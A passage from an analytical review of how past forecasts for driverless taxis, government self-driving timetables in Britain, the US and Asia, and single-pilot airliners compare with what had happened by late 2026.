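How Tesla compares with Waymo depends on the measure. On 17 November Tesla overtook Waymo in Texas's register of driverless vehicles, with 1,507 cars to Waymo's 1,321, but registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers. In October Musk declared victory after Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week. Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026). Musk's pay package includes a target of a million robotaxis in operation, more than 700 times the present fleet.

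### Waymo's record

Waymo is the main reason any of the taxi forecasts came true, but it missed its own early forecast. In 2012 Google, which then ran the project, forecast that self-driving cars would be commercially available before 2017. If a taxi ride counts as commercially available, the Phoenix service of October 2020 was nearly four years late. Google had allowed roughly four and a half years and needed a little over eight, a slip ratio of about 1.8. If only a car for sale counts, the forecast missed by much more.

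Waymo gave its first ride on public roads with nobody at the wheel in Austin in 2015, and took five more years to turn that capability into a public service. Growth was slow for several years after that. Waymo at first limited who could use its service in San Francisco, but by September 2024 it had opened the service to riders across the city. Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that the company went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in about ten cities in spring 2026. Waymo (2026) reported 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the previous year's number.

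Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities by its own count. Las Vegas followed two weeks later, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, but the London service planned for the same month had no permit. Waymo says it took its "first public riders" in San Diego and Tampa on 1 September, and from 14 October it let anyone there download the app and order a car. Under the strict criterion used earlier, that any adult can order a ride, those two cities opened on 14 October.

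Waymo's newer forecasts concern scale. In December 2025 the company wrote in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Hubbard reports that California's regulator recorded about 357,000 a week in September, only 8 per cent above the April peak. If California stays at that level, Waymo's dozen cities outside the state would have to supply about 643,000 rides a week to meet the forecast. That is some 54,000 per city, more than the whole company provided each week in May 2024. Waymo seems likely to miss the forecast, though it still has a few weeks left.

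Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (DiMauro, 2026; Collins, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*), which would mean adding as many cars in ten weeks as it had accumulated since it started. Waymo has borrowed $5 billion to pay for expansion. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

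Rides are a better measure of use than cars or miles, because more cars do not always mean more passengers. In California, Waymo drove 18 per cent more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. Nearly 48 per cent of those miles had no rider aboard. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing new areas.

The safety evidence has grown along with the service. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. That distance is close to the roughly 300 million miles needed to draw any conclusion about deaths alone, but the published figure combines deaths with serious injuries. The analysis is also Waymo's own and covers five metropolitan areas.

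Some people overcorrected after the early failures. In 2019 Autocar wrote that robotaxis might be 10 to 20 years away for anyone outside Phoenix. The review also lists a 2022 forecast from Zoox, a driverless-taxi company owned by Amazon, that the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years off. Four years later Zoox was running a service in Las Vegas. Zoox may have meant a much wider deployment, but the forecast as recorded was far too late.

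### Forecasts of market share

Forecasts of how widely automated vehicles would be used were the furthest from what happened. In most of those that Agrawal and colleagues found, automated vehicles (nearly always meaning Level 4 or 5) made up about 10 to 25 per cent of the whole fleet by 2030 and more than 50 per cent by 2050. Bolder forecasts came in 2018, when Simons and colleagues expected the share to reach 10 per cent by 2022 and Yankelevich and colleagues expected 20 per cent by 2028.

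Waymo's 4,000 cars and the 1,507 that Tesla has registered in Texas come to about 5,500. Rounding up to 6,000 allows for smaller operators. Americans have roughly 290 million registered vehicles, so the driverless share is:

6,000 ÷ 290,000,000 = 0.002 per cent

Ten per cent would be 29 million vehicles, about 4,800 times as many. The fleet would have to grow more than eightfold every year for four years to get there by the end of 2030. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars on schedule at the end of 2027 and then multiplies its fleet by five in each of the next three years, it would have 2.5 million cars at the end of 2030, still under 1 per cent. Americans also buy only about 16 million new vehicles a year, so every new vehicle sold from early 2029 would have to be driverless to reach 29 million by the end of 2030.

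Counting vehicles understates the use of taxis, which drive much more than private cars. Waymo's total rose from 171 million miles at the end of 2025 to 270 million at the end of June 2026, a rate of about 200 million miles a year. Americans drive around 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share of driving was about 0.006 per cent. This is three times its share of vehicles, but the difference has no practical effect on the assessment of the 2030 forecasts.

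The present size of the driverless fleet does not rule out the 2050 forecasts. Going from 6,000 driverless vehicles to 145 million, half of today's total fleet, in 24 years would take average growth of about 52 per cent a year. Waymo's weekly rides grew far faster than that, increasing tenfold in the two years to spring 2026, but no company has sustained 52 per cent annual growth for decades with a product as expensive as a car.

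## Driverless cars: the dates given by governments

Governments also give dates for driverless cars, and unlike companies, they decide when the cars become legal. A ministry can keep a promise about rules on its own, but a promise to have cars on the road by a certain date also depends on a company being ready. British ministers have made both kinds of promise since 2017, sometimes in the same announcement.

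### Britain's dates, 2017 to 2025

In the Budget of 22 November 2017, the government said it "wants to see" fully self-driving cars, "without a human operator", on British roads by 2021. This wording makes 2021 a target, but it is less clear what was meant to happen by then. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Budget 2017* (2017), took 2021 as the date by which companies could test such cars, because the next sentence of the Budget promised rules for testing. Most readers would have taken it to mean that the cars would be in use.

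The government missed the target even on the easier reading. In February 2019 the Department for Transport announced that it was developing a process for trials with no safety driver in or outside the vehicle. It now called the target a "commitment" and said this work showed that it was "on track" to meet it. Early in 2022 the department admitted that no such trial had taken place, according to Transport Network's *UK adrift on self-driving car targets*. It said the reason was that the technology was not ready for complex British roads, and denied that regulation was a barrier. In its own code of practice, however, it still told companies that the law required a driver or operator ready to take control.

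If the target meant cars the public could use, it was still unmet on 5 December 2026, 3,300 days after the Budget. The deadline, the end of 2021, was 1,500 days after the Budget, so the slip ratio is at least 2.2 (3,300 ÷ 1,500).

Ministers had meanwhile set a date for something easier, an automated lane-keeping system. It drives the car within a single lane and hands control back to the driver when necessary, which puts it at Level 3. In August 2020 the department thought new cars were likely to have the system from spring 2021. In April 2021 it said that the first self-driving vehicles, meaning cars with this system, "could be on UK roads by the end of this year". Edmund King, president of the motoring organisation the AA, objected that the system was a long way from self-driving. The department missed both dates. Germany's regulator approved a Level 3 system made by Mercedes-Benz in December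 2021.

The next plan came in August 2022. Pinsent Masons reported that the government was working towards having self-driving vehicles on public roads and the legal framework in operation by 2025. The government also expected "commercial deployment pilots" in 2023 and 2024. Ben Gardner, a lawyer at the firm, welcomed the plan but called the task huge and warned that getting the laws through Parliament might take a long time. Parliament did not pass the main Act until May 2024, and the detailed regulations are still unfinished.

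The forecast of pilot schemes did come true, on a generous reading. From May 2023, self-driving buses with a safety driver at the wheel carried fare-paying passengers across the Forth Road Bridge in Scotland.

When the Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, the transport secretary, Mark Harper, said that self-driving vehicles "can be rolled out on British roads as soon as 2026", as Highways Magazine reported. "As soon as" gives only an earliest date, like Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions, so no delay could prove Harper wrong. Still, a year later, Auto Express' *Driverless cars won’t get UK green light until 2027* described 2026 as the date "promised by the last government".

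In May 2025 the department, by then under a Labour government, revised its timetable again. It told the BBC that it "will implement self-driving vehicle legislation in the second half of 2027", which is a timetable for rulemaking.

On 10 June 2025 the Department for Transport brought part of the plan forward again. In *Driving Innovation* (2025), the new transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, promised pilots of small taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026. The services would have no safety driver, and the public might be able to book them through an app. The pilots would not include private cars.

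| Date of statement | Event and date given | Kind of statement | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Fully self-driving cars on UK roads by 2021 | Target | Missed, by at least 4.9 years |
| April 2021 | Lane-keeping cars on the road by the end of 2021 | Possibility ("could") | Missed |
| August 2022 | Vehicles and legal framework in operation by 2025 | Target and rulemaking timetable | Both missed |
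| May 2024 | Rollout "as soon as 2026" | Earliest date | Cannot be missed |
| May 2025 | Act implemented in the second half of 2027 | Rulemaking timetable | Not yet due |
| June 2025 | Pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026 | Rulemaking timetable and target | Permits available on time, no pilot running |

The slide rate should leave out the lane-keeping date, which concerns a different event. Taking the end of each period named, the date moved from December 2021 to December 2027 between the statements of November 2017 and May 2025:

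slide rate = 6 years ÷ 7.5 years = 0.8

Government forecasts put driverless cars about four years away in 2017 and about two and a half years away in May 2025. The expected date had therefore moved back about six years in seven and a half. It slipped by 0.8 years per year between the first two forecasts, 0.6 between 2022 and 2024, and 1 in the following year.

Ending the series with the spring 2026 pilots instead would lower the overall rate to 0.6, but it would make the government's forecasts look better than they were, because a small pilot is easier to arrange than general use. The 0.8 figure itself combines a target for cars with a timetable for laws. It measures how the headline date moved, which is the date a city or an employer would have planned around.

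### The argument over the 2025 delay

When the government moved its date to 2027, Uber said it was ready to launch driverless taxis in Britain. Sarfraz Maredia, its head of autonomous vehicles, said in the department's June announcement that Uber already provided tens of thousands of driverless trips a month abroad through its partners. Oxa, an Oxford company that makes self-driving software, had been asking for faster rules since 2024. The trade body techUK warned that Britain must not fall behind other countries.

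Saber Fallah, a professor of safe AI at the University of Surrey, defended the delay in *Is the UK right to delay the rollout of self-driving vehicles?* (2025). He argued that a system must decide reliably in complicated real conditions as well as perform well in ideal ones. He added that these systems often cannot explain their decisions or adapt to unusual situations, so regulators would be certifying a process they could not follow. He wanted "traceable reasoning" and testing by both formal methods and simulation.

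Fallah's first point is the stronger one. A year later, the London Assembly Transport Committee, which scrutinises the mayor's transport policy, made a similar objection in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). It noted that the companies' safety claims rest on studies in American cities, and was not convinced that the claims would hold on London's more complex roads. The committee had also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there, and who questioned the claims themselves.

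Requiring traceable reasoning before launch is harder to justify, because examiners can judge from how a vehicle drives whether it meets the Act's standard. Waymo established its injury record in the United States without having to explain each decision to a regulator.

The government opened a legal route to driverless services in May 2026, a year after Uber said it was ready, but Uber's London cars still have drivers. This only partly tests Uber's claim, because either the cars or the officials could have been slow, though a company that was ready in 2025 had a year to prepare its application.

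### Three approvals

Ministers laid the permit regulations before Parliament on 23 April 2026 and promised the scheme "from this spring" in a statement (UK Parliament (2026)). The scheme took effect on 15 May, and the government began accepting applications for pilots a week later. The department therefore met its date for authorisation, at least in the sense that companies could apply. A company needs three approvals to carry paying passengers in London with nobody at the wheel.

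The first is a listing, which requires the Vehicle Certification Agency to find that the vehicle can safely drive itself in the area where it will operate. The list comes from a 2018 law and will be used until the full authorisation scheme replaces it in the second half of 2027.

The second is an automated passenger services permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which acts for the national government. Transport for London (TfL), which answers to the mayor, licenses ordinary taxis and minicabs in London.

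The third is TfL's consent. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives a local licensing authority, such as TfL, six weeks from the day of a written request to answer. If it does not answer in that time, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed.

The time limit matters because TfL has shown little urgency. In April 2026 it warned that no existing autonomous vehicle met its licensing standards for carrying paying passengers (Stonham, 2026, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*). In July its director of strategy, Christina Calderato, said she did not think TfL was "in a rush" to publish its guidance on consent (Popa). By October TfL had still given no date for the guidance, and the government responded that month by clarifying that permits could go ahead without it.

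The national government is keener. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (2026), a letter sent to the committee in June, describes London as "likely to play a leading role in early deployments". The committee wants the government to let TfL issue permits. Until then, it wants TfL to consider road danger, congestion, wheelchair access and the safety of passengers who fall ill or are attacked in a car with no driver. Committee members had heard of driverless cars hesitating in traffic and getting in the way of emergency services.

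These questions are reasonable, but any of them could also be grounds for a written refusal. A forecast for London therefore has to allow for disagreement between two levels of government as well as the technology.

### The taxis in London

On 3 September 2026 Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London, in Ford Mustang Mach-E cars fitted with Wayve's driving system. Wayve called it the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service, but it is not driverless. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category that covers minicabs. A licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, ready to intervene, and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is driving.

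The two companies chose this route because the permit route required approvals that nobody had yet obtained. They began with 15 licensed cars. Maredia told the Associated Press that the approval process for removing the driver was "still playing out" and that it was unclear how long it would take (*Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). The drivers were still in the cars on 1 November, according to EconoTimes (*Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*, 2026).

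Popa says the cars have a driver for legal rather than technical reasons. Popa is right about the licence, but that doesn't establish whether the cars could operate without a driver. Officials would find that out at the listing stage.

In October 2025 Waymo announced that it would offer rides in London in 2026 with nobody at the wheel, and it gave more detail early in 2026. The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis* reported a planned launch by the fourth quarter, and the engineering institution IET reported that Waymo aimed to start "as early as September". According to Popa, Waymo planned a passenger pilot in April and a commercial service in September.

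Neither happened on time. Waymo's cars began driving themselves in London on 14 April, but only as a test with a specialist on board. On 24 September Waymo confirmed that it would use the permit route but gave no launch date, according to *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride* (2026), an assessment by the forecasting company FutureSearch. TfL reported on 21 October that no vehicle had been listed and that it had received no request for consent. At the start of November Waymo still had no listing or permit. On 6 November the permit agency would not confirm that it held an application from Waymo, and late that month Waymo still stated on its British website that it was not offering commercial rides.

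The empty list also means that the 2021 lane-keeping forecast has apparently not come true yet, because British law treats a car as driving itself only once it is on the list.

Waymo will almost certainly miss the fourth-quarter date, which has not quite passed. Even if Waymo had a listing and the permit agency were ready to act on 5 December, TfL could take until mid-January to answer. FutureSearch assumes that Waymo will get the listing and permit in the first three quarters of 2027. After adding the months that Waymo usually spends on free or staff-only rides, it considers early 2028 the most plausible time for a paid service to start. That would be about six years after the date in the 2017 Budget.

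The government therefore partly kept its promise of June 2025. It said that firms "will be able to pilot" driverless services from spring 2026, and they have been able to apply since 15 May. It also said that pilots were set to start that spring, but more than six months after the end of May, none had started.

### The American chart and the 2029 standards

In the United States, Waymo was selling driverless rides in about a dozen cities by autumn 2026, even though NHTSA has no standard for how well an automated vehicle must drive. A federal date for such a standard is therefore not a forecast of when Americans will be able to use driverless cars.

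Since the late 2010s, NHTSA's website has carried something close to a deployment forecast, a chart called "Five Eras of Safety" that begins with cruise control and seat belts in 1950. The chart lists partially automated features, such as lane-keeping assistance and traffic-jam assistance, in the fourth era, from 2016 to 2025. It lists fully automated features in the fifth, from 2025 on, with a highway autopilot as the example.

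The chart does not show whether the date was an estimate or a hope, and "from 2025 on" has no end date. The other eras list equipment in cars that people buy, so a fair test is whether an American could buy a car by 31 December 2025 that did all the driving, at least on highways. NHTSA's forecast failed that test. The agency still states on its website that no vehicle on sale is fully automated and that all of them require the driver's full attention. The fourth era was accurate but not much of a forecast, since carmakers were selling adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance before 2016.

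The chart did not distinguish between private cars and taxis. Its forecast was too early for private cars. It would have served a planner better for taxis, although it was too late for them, because Waymo's public service was running in Phoenix five years before the fifth era was due to begin.

NHTSA's newer date is a target for finishing rules. On 16 July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that officials aim to finish new requirements for automated driving before President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) carries the interview, which is the original source of the date. Morrison wants to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things a vehicle must be able to do on the road, and a test for each. He wants manufacturers to be able to know "with certainty" whether their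 vehicles pass.

NHTSA's own publications are vaguer. Its March 2026 report to Congress (NHTSA, 2026) describes research on how to test automated driving, including tests that mix real and virtual objects, but gives no date for a standard. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* also gives no date, but it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the "first-ever AV performance standards". Three years from the summer of 2026 is the summer of 2029, several months after the date Morrison gave. NHTSA could use the consortium's early results, but the schedule leaves no room for delay.

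NHTSA's rulemaking has barely begun. The agency planned to publish an advance notice in October 2026, asking for comments before it proposes anything. In September, Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the agency was still preparing the notice and that specific requirements were far from final. The agency would then publish a proposal, take a second round of comments and issue the final rule.

As a rough guide, NHTSA took two years to go from proposal to final rule when it adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without driving controls in March 2022. That rule only adjusted existing tests, whereas the new one needs tests that do not yet exist. If NHTSA published the new proposal in early 2027 and the final rule two years later, it would just meet its date, with no time left for lawsuits or disputes over the tests.

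A final rule would not bind carmakers at once either. In 2024 NHTSA required better automatic emergency braking in new cars from September 2029. In November 2026 it proposed moving that deadline to September 2031 (Perez 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The proposal would move the deadline back two years after about two and a half years, a slide rate of 0.8, the same as Britain's. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the department would propose it while speeding up driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

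Meanwhile, NHTSA is letting more cars onto the road without waiting for the standard. It has given Zoox a two-year exemption to run its vehicles commercially. It has also proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla's Cybercab. The new standard may not arrive until tens of thousands of driverless cars are already carrying passengers.

### Singapore, Japan and China

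In November 2017, Singapore's transport ministry announced that driverless buses would serve three new districts from 2022. None was in service by the end of that year. The Land Transport Authority did not name the companies that would run the first shuttles in Punggol, one of the three districts, until September 2025, and those shuttles were to begin with safety operators aboard.

Japan set a smaller goal and came much closer to meeting it. In 2021 its industry and transport ministries aimed to have a Level 4 passenger service, with staff only monitoring it remotely, by 31 March 2023, the end of the 2022 fiscal year. The transport ministry approved the vehicle on 30 March, but the service opened in the town of Eiheiji on 21 May, 51 days late. Its small electric carts travel at about 12 kilometres an hour along two kilometres of a former railway line.

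The Japanese government then set a goal of about 50 driverless services by March 2026 and more than 100 two years later. In spring 2025, only about ten services had Level 4 approval. Opening one service on a quiet path had taken less than two years, but each additional town needed its own route, vehicles and permission.

China set three goals for 2025 and met two. In February 2020, eleven government bodies called for large-scale production of Level 3 cars and commercial use of Level 4 cars in specific settings. That November, China's society of automotive engineers published a roadmap, drawn up under the industry ministry's guidance, with a third goal that Level 2 and Level 3 cars together make up more than half of new car sales.

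| Goal for 2025 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 2 and 3 above 50 per cent of new sales | Level 2 systems in 62.6 per cent of new passenger cars, January to July 2025 | Met |
| Level 3 cars in large-scale production | First two models approved in December 2025, for limited stretches of road | Missed |
| Level 4 cars in commercial use in specific settings | Baidu charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing from August 2022 | Met, three years early |

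The sales goal sounded the most ambitious of the three, but carmakers met it almost entirely with Level 2 systems, which require the driver to watch the road. If the roadmap had set a separate share for Level 3, China would have missed it, because no Level 3 car had approval until the last weeks of the year. China met the Level 4 goal early, partly because "specific settings" could mean a few districts of one city.

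## Airliners flown by one pilot

European law requires two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft makers have proposed two ways to fly with fewer. In extended minimum crew operations, two pilots share the take-off and landing, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, one pilot is alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

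Both proposals keep a human in charge but rely on automation for the second pilot's work, which includes checking the first pilot's decisions and taking over if that pilot falls ill. The cruise proposal is for long-haul flights, which often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns to rest.

### Dates from the industry

The Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer aimed to have an airliner that one pilot could fly by 2020. In 2017 the consulting firm Oliver Wyman expected single-pilot airliners within three to five years, and the Swiss bank UBS forecast that remotely controlled planes would be technically possible by 2025. In June 2021 Reuters reported a more modest plan by Airbus and the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific to start flying the long-haul A350 in 2025 with one pilot at the controls during the cruise.

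| Source | Event | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embraer | An airliner that one pilot can fly | 2020 | Missed, by at least 5.9 years |
| Oliver Wyman | Single-pilot airliners | 2022 at the latest | Missed, by at least 3.9 years |
| UBS | Remotely controlled planes technically possible | 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Airbus and Cathay Pacific | One pilot in the cruise | 2025 | Missed, by at least 11 months |

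The UBS forecast was already literally true when the bank made it. In 1984 NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) flew a Boeing 720 airliner by remote control and crashed it in the California desert to test a fuel additive. No company has shown that such flights are "possible" in the stricter sense of being safe enough for passengers.

There was reason to doubt the Airbus date when it was announced, because it left four and a half years to design the system, certify it and change the law on crew numbers. A European study of whether smaller crews could be safe took three of those years and ended six months before that date.

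### The regulator's two roadmaps

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published two timelines that mention single-pilot airliners. Both are in plans for regulating artificial intelligence. The plans sort AI systems into three levels: Level 1 systems assist a human, Level 2 systems work with one, and Level 3 systems act largely by themselves.

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) has a chapter on the expected time frame. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) updates it.

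| Event | Date in the 2020 roadmap | Date in the 2023 roadmap | Slide rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approvals of machine learning | 2025 | 2025 | 0 |
| Single-pilot airliners | 2030 | About 2035 | 1.5 |
| Autonomous airliners | 2035 | 2050 or later | At least 4.6 |

In the three and a quarter years between the roadmaps, the single-pilot date moved back five years and the date for autonomous airliners moved back at least 15, so both events were further away in 2023 than in 2020. The nearest date did not move. EASA had a practical basis for it, because companies had already applied for approval of systems that made limited use of machine learning.

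EASA took its dates for airliners from the industry, so they are not an independent check on the industry's own forecasts. The 2020 chart labels them an "EU industry prognostic" and attributes the dates for large aircraft to the roadmaps of "major players". In 2023 EASA wrote that 2035 was "not a formal target but rather a prediction" based on what the main companies expected.

EASA still found the early dates useful. It wrote in the second roadmap that they had led it to set an "aggressive" timetable, so that guidance was ready for the first applicants. A regulator loses little by preparing for a technology that comes late, but an airline that trained fewer pilots because it expected single-pilot flights in 2030 could be short of crew.

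In 2023, EASA ruled out single-pilot flights before 2030 but thought that having one pilot at the controls during cruise might be possible by 2027, eight years earlier than in its roadmap. The two dates may refer to different events, with 2027 for permitting an airline to do this using conventional automation and the roadmap's date for approving AI that assists the lone pilot. EASA did not make that distinction clear when it published the dates.

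### How the 2025 study worked

In June 2025 EASA published the results of a three-year study of both proposals. The European Union funded the study and the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led it, with partners including the German Aerospace Centre and the consultancy Deep Blue. The researchers assessed whether flights with a reduced crew could be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

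Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) bring together the findings on cruise flights in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They first described how a normal crew handles more than 20 situations, such as a fuel leak, a storm ahead or a sick passenger, and then worked out what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two experiments in realistic flight simulators.

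One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined tiredness, boredom and the effects of waking up. The other, in an A350 simulator, tested how a lone pilot coped with normal flight and with failures. The researchers planned for one pilot to be alone for 150 minutes, including the time it took to wake and brief the other pilot. Few pilots took part in the A320 experiment, and Rutten and colleagues advise caution in interpreting its results.

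### The hazards of flying alone

Someone has to notice when a pilot becomes incapacitated. In an older simulator study, colleagues took 90 seconds on average, and up to four minutes, to detect subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues wanted an automatic monitor to match that performance, but found no single instrument that could measure every kind of incapacitation. Cameras can track how often a pilot's eyes close, though sunglasses and changing light may interfere. A co-pilot also notices sweating, a change of skin colour or an odd command, and can ask what is wrong.

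Tiredness is a much more common problem than sudden illness. In the survey, pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, whereas full medical incapacitation happens less than once in a million flight hours. The survey did not define "subtle", so the higher figure probably includes many pilots who were exhausted. An alert colleague in the next seat makes a drowsy pilot less dangerous.

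The A320 experiment supports this concern. Four-fifths of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and those flying alone reported being bored throughout. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes or so, but they might miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

A resting pilot can't help much right after waking. Earlier research found that the grogginess, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. European guidance already lets a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking the controls, but the proposed rest is much longer. Most pilots in the simulator also found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period, and several called it unrealistic, especially if the captain was the one waking up.

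If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

Pilots also catch each other's mistakes. In one simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the error only when the second pilot returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found nothing that could replace a colleague's judgement across all of them.

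Toilet breaks were a more ordinary difficulty. A pilot flying alone must stay belted in, and the solo period in the experiments lasted two and a half hours. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average.

### What the researchers concluded

EASA stated that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is a weaker claim than saying that cruise flight with one pilot is dangerous. The simulator results were mixed. Lone pilots in the A320 experiment rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and the researchers detected no effect of grogginess on performance. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as otherwise, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

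The conclusion therefore rests mostly on a lack of evidence. Aircraft makers told Rutten and colleagues that their new aircraft would monitor the pilot and help with failures, but did not provide details of those systems, so the researchers could not assess them or count their benefits. A company with a good pilot monitor could still change the conclusion if it lets regulators examine the system.

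The researchers also doubted the business case. Assuming that the legal limits on pilots' duty hours stayed the same, they expected airlines to save nothing and to pay for new equipment and training. Using fewer pilots on long flights would save money only if regulators also changed those limits, so forecasting cruise flights with one pilot partly means forecasting that second rule change.

News coverage overstated the scope of the finding. Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, quoted the conclusion as applying to "one-pilot crew operations", but EASA's own sentence covers only the cruise proposal. A separate report from the study covers flights with one pilot throughout.

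### One pilot for the whole flight

*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) considers replacing the second pilot with a flight attendant, an operator on the ground, or automation. An airline could train flight attendants as reserves, but would have to keep them in practice and put one on every flight. An operator on the ground could watch over several aircraft and step in when needed, but this would require a secure and reliable radio link, and the operator might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded.

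One pilot can already fly certain small jets, but the researchers rejected simply applying the same rules to today's airliners. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash.

Accident data from the 1980s show the value of a second pilot. In the United States, 32 pilots became incapacitated on charter and similar commercial flights, and 32 people died, all of them on flights with a single pilot. In all 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot brought the aircraft under control. Some small aircraft can now land themselves in an emergency, so pilot incapacitation might kill fewer people today.

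An airliner with one pilot would need more than automatic landing. If the pilot collapsed during take-off or landing, a monitor would have to notice almost instantly, and the aircraft would then have to choose an airport, fly there and land. Rutten and colleagues concluded that such an aircraft must in practice be "capable of autonomous flight". The pilot's main job would be to make decisions when something unexpected happened.

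This casts doubt on the sequence in EASA's roadmaps, which put single-pilot airliners at least five years before autonomous ones, and about 15 years before in the 2023 version. If single-pilot airliners need nearly all the technology of autonomous ones, the gap has to come from authorisation and public trust. An optimistic date for single-pilot flights would then imply an optimistic date for aircraft that can fly themselves.

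### Airbus, the unions and EASA's new plan

In a December 2022 presentation, Airbus said it wanted to design an aircraft that could deal with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reduce the work of flying, make errors less likely and let pilots take a safe toilet break. The study used current cockpits as its reference, so it does not refute this plan. It does show that a 2025 start was unrealistic, because the essential equipment was still unproven in the middle of that year.

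Unions object in principle to airliners flown by one pilot. In 2019 the US Air Line Pilots Association published a paper on the dangers of single-pilot operations. The International Transport Workers' Federation, in *Safety Starts With 2*, calls any reduction in cockpit crew "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. The federation also describes smaller crews as the start of wider job losses in aviation, so its interest in the outcome goes beyond safety. The study supports the federation's warning about current aircraft but not a permanent ban, because EASA has left open what better technology might allow.

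The dispute affected how the researchers worked. They consulted Airbus, Embraer, Dassault and two international pilots' associations, according to Ferraiuolo's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025). In September 2023 EASA asked the team to stop updating and promoting its website. The team also dropped plans for a LinkedIn account, and EASA decided that the team should not appear at public events. Ferraiuolo cites the subject's sensitivity as one reason.

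EASA had changed course before the final reports came out. Its safety plan of January 2025 concentrates on putting advanced cockpit technology into aircraft that still have two pilots. In the longer term, EASA foresees a "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew and reduces their workload. It will consider smaller crews only if the technology demonstrably improves safety on normal flights, and its summary of the plan gives no year for that decision.

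Cruise flights could still begin by 2027, as suggested earlier, but almost certainly won't. Within about a year, manufacturers would have to finish the equipment, gather evidence from two-pilot flights and get it approved, and the EU would have to change its law. EASA's statement that single-pilot flights would not come before 2030 will probably prove correct, but it was much easier to get right because it only set a lower limit.

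### The first approval of machine learning

EASA did much better with its forecast that the first machine-learning system would be approved in 2025. Machine-learning software relies on patterns learned from data, so examiners cannot check it line by line against a written design as they would ordinary software.

One early candidate for certification was a Daedalean camera system that spots other aircraft. AIN (2025) reported in June that Daedalean had completed two of four audits and expected certification by the end of the year. That autumn AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. Dubois thought, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, that a runway warning system might be approved before one that detects traffic.

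Embraer had such a system for its E2 airliners. As the aircraft comes in to land, the system keeps checking whether there is enough room to stop, based on the aircraft's speed, weight, flap settings and braking ability, and the state of the runway. If there is not, it warns the crew, who can abandon the landing or brake differently. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) stresses that the captain still makes the decision.

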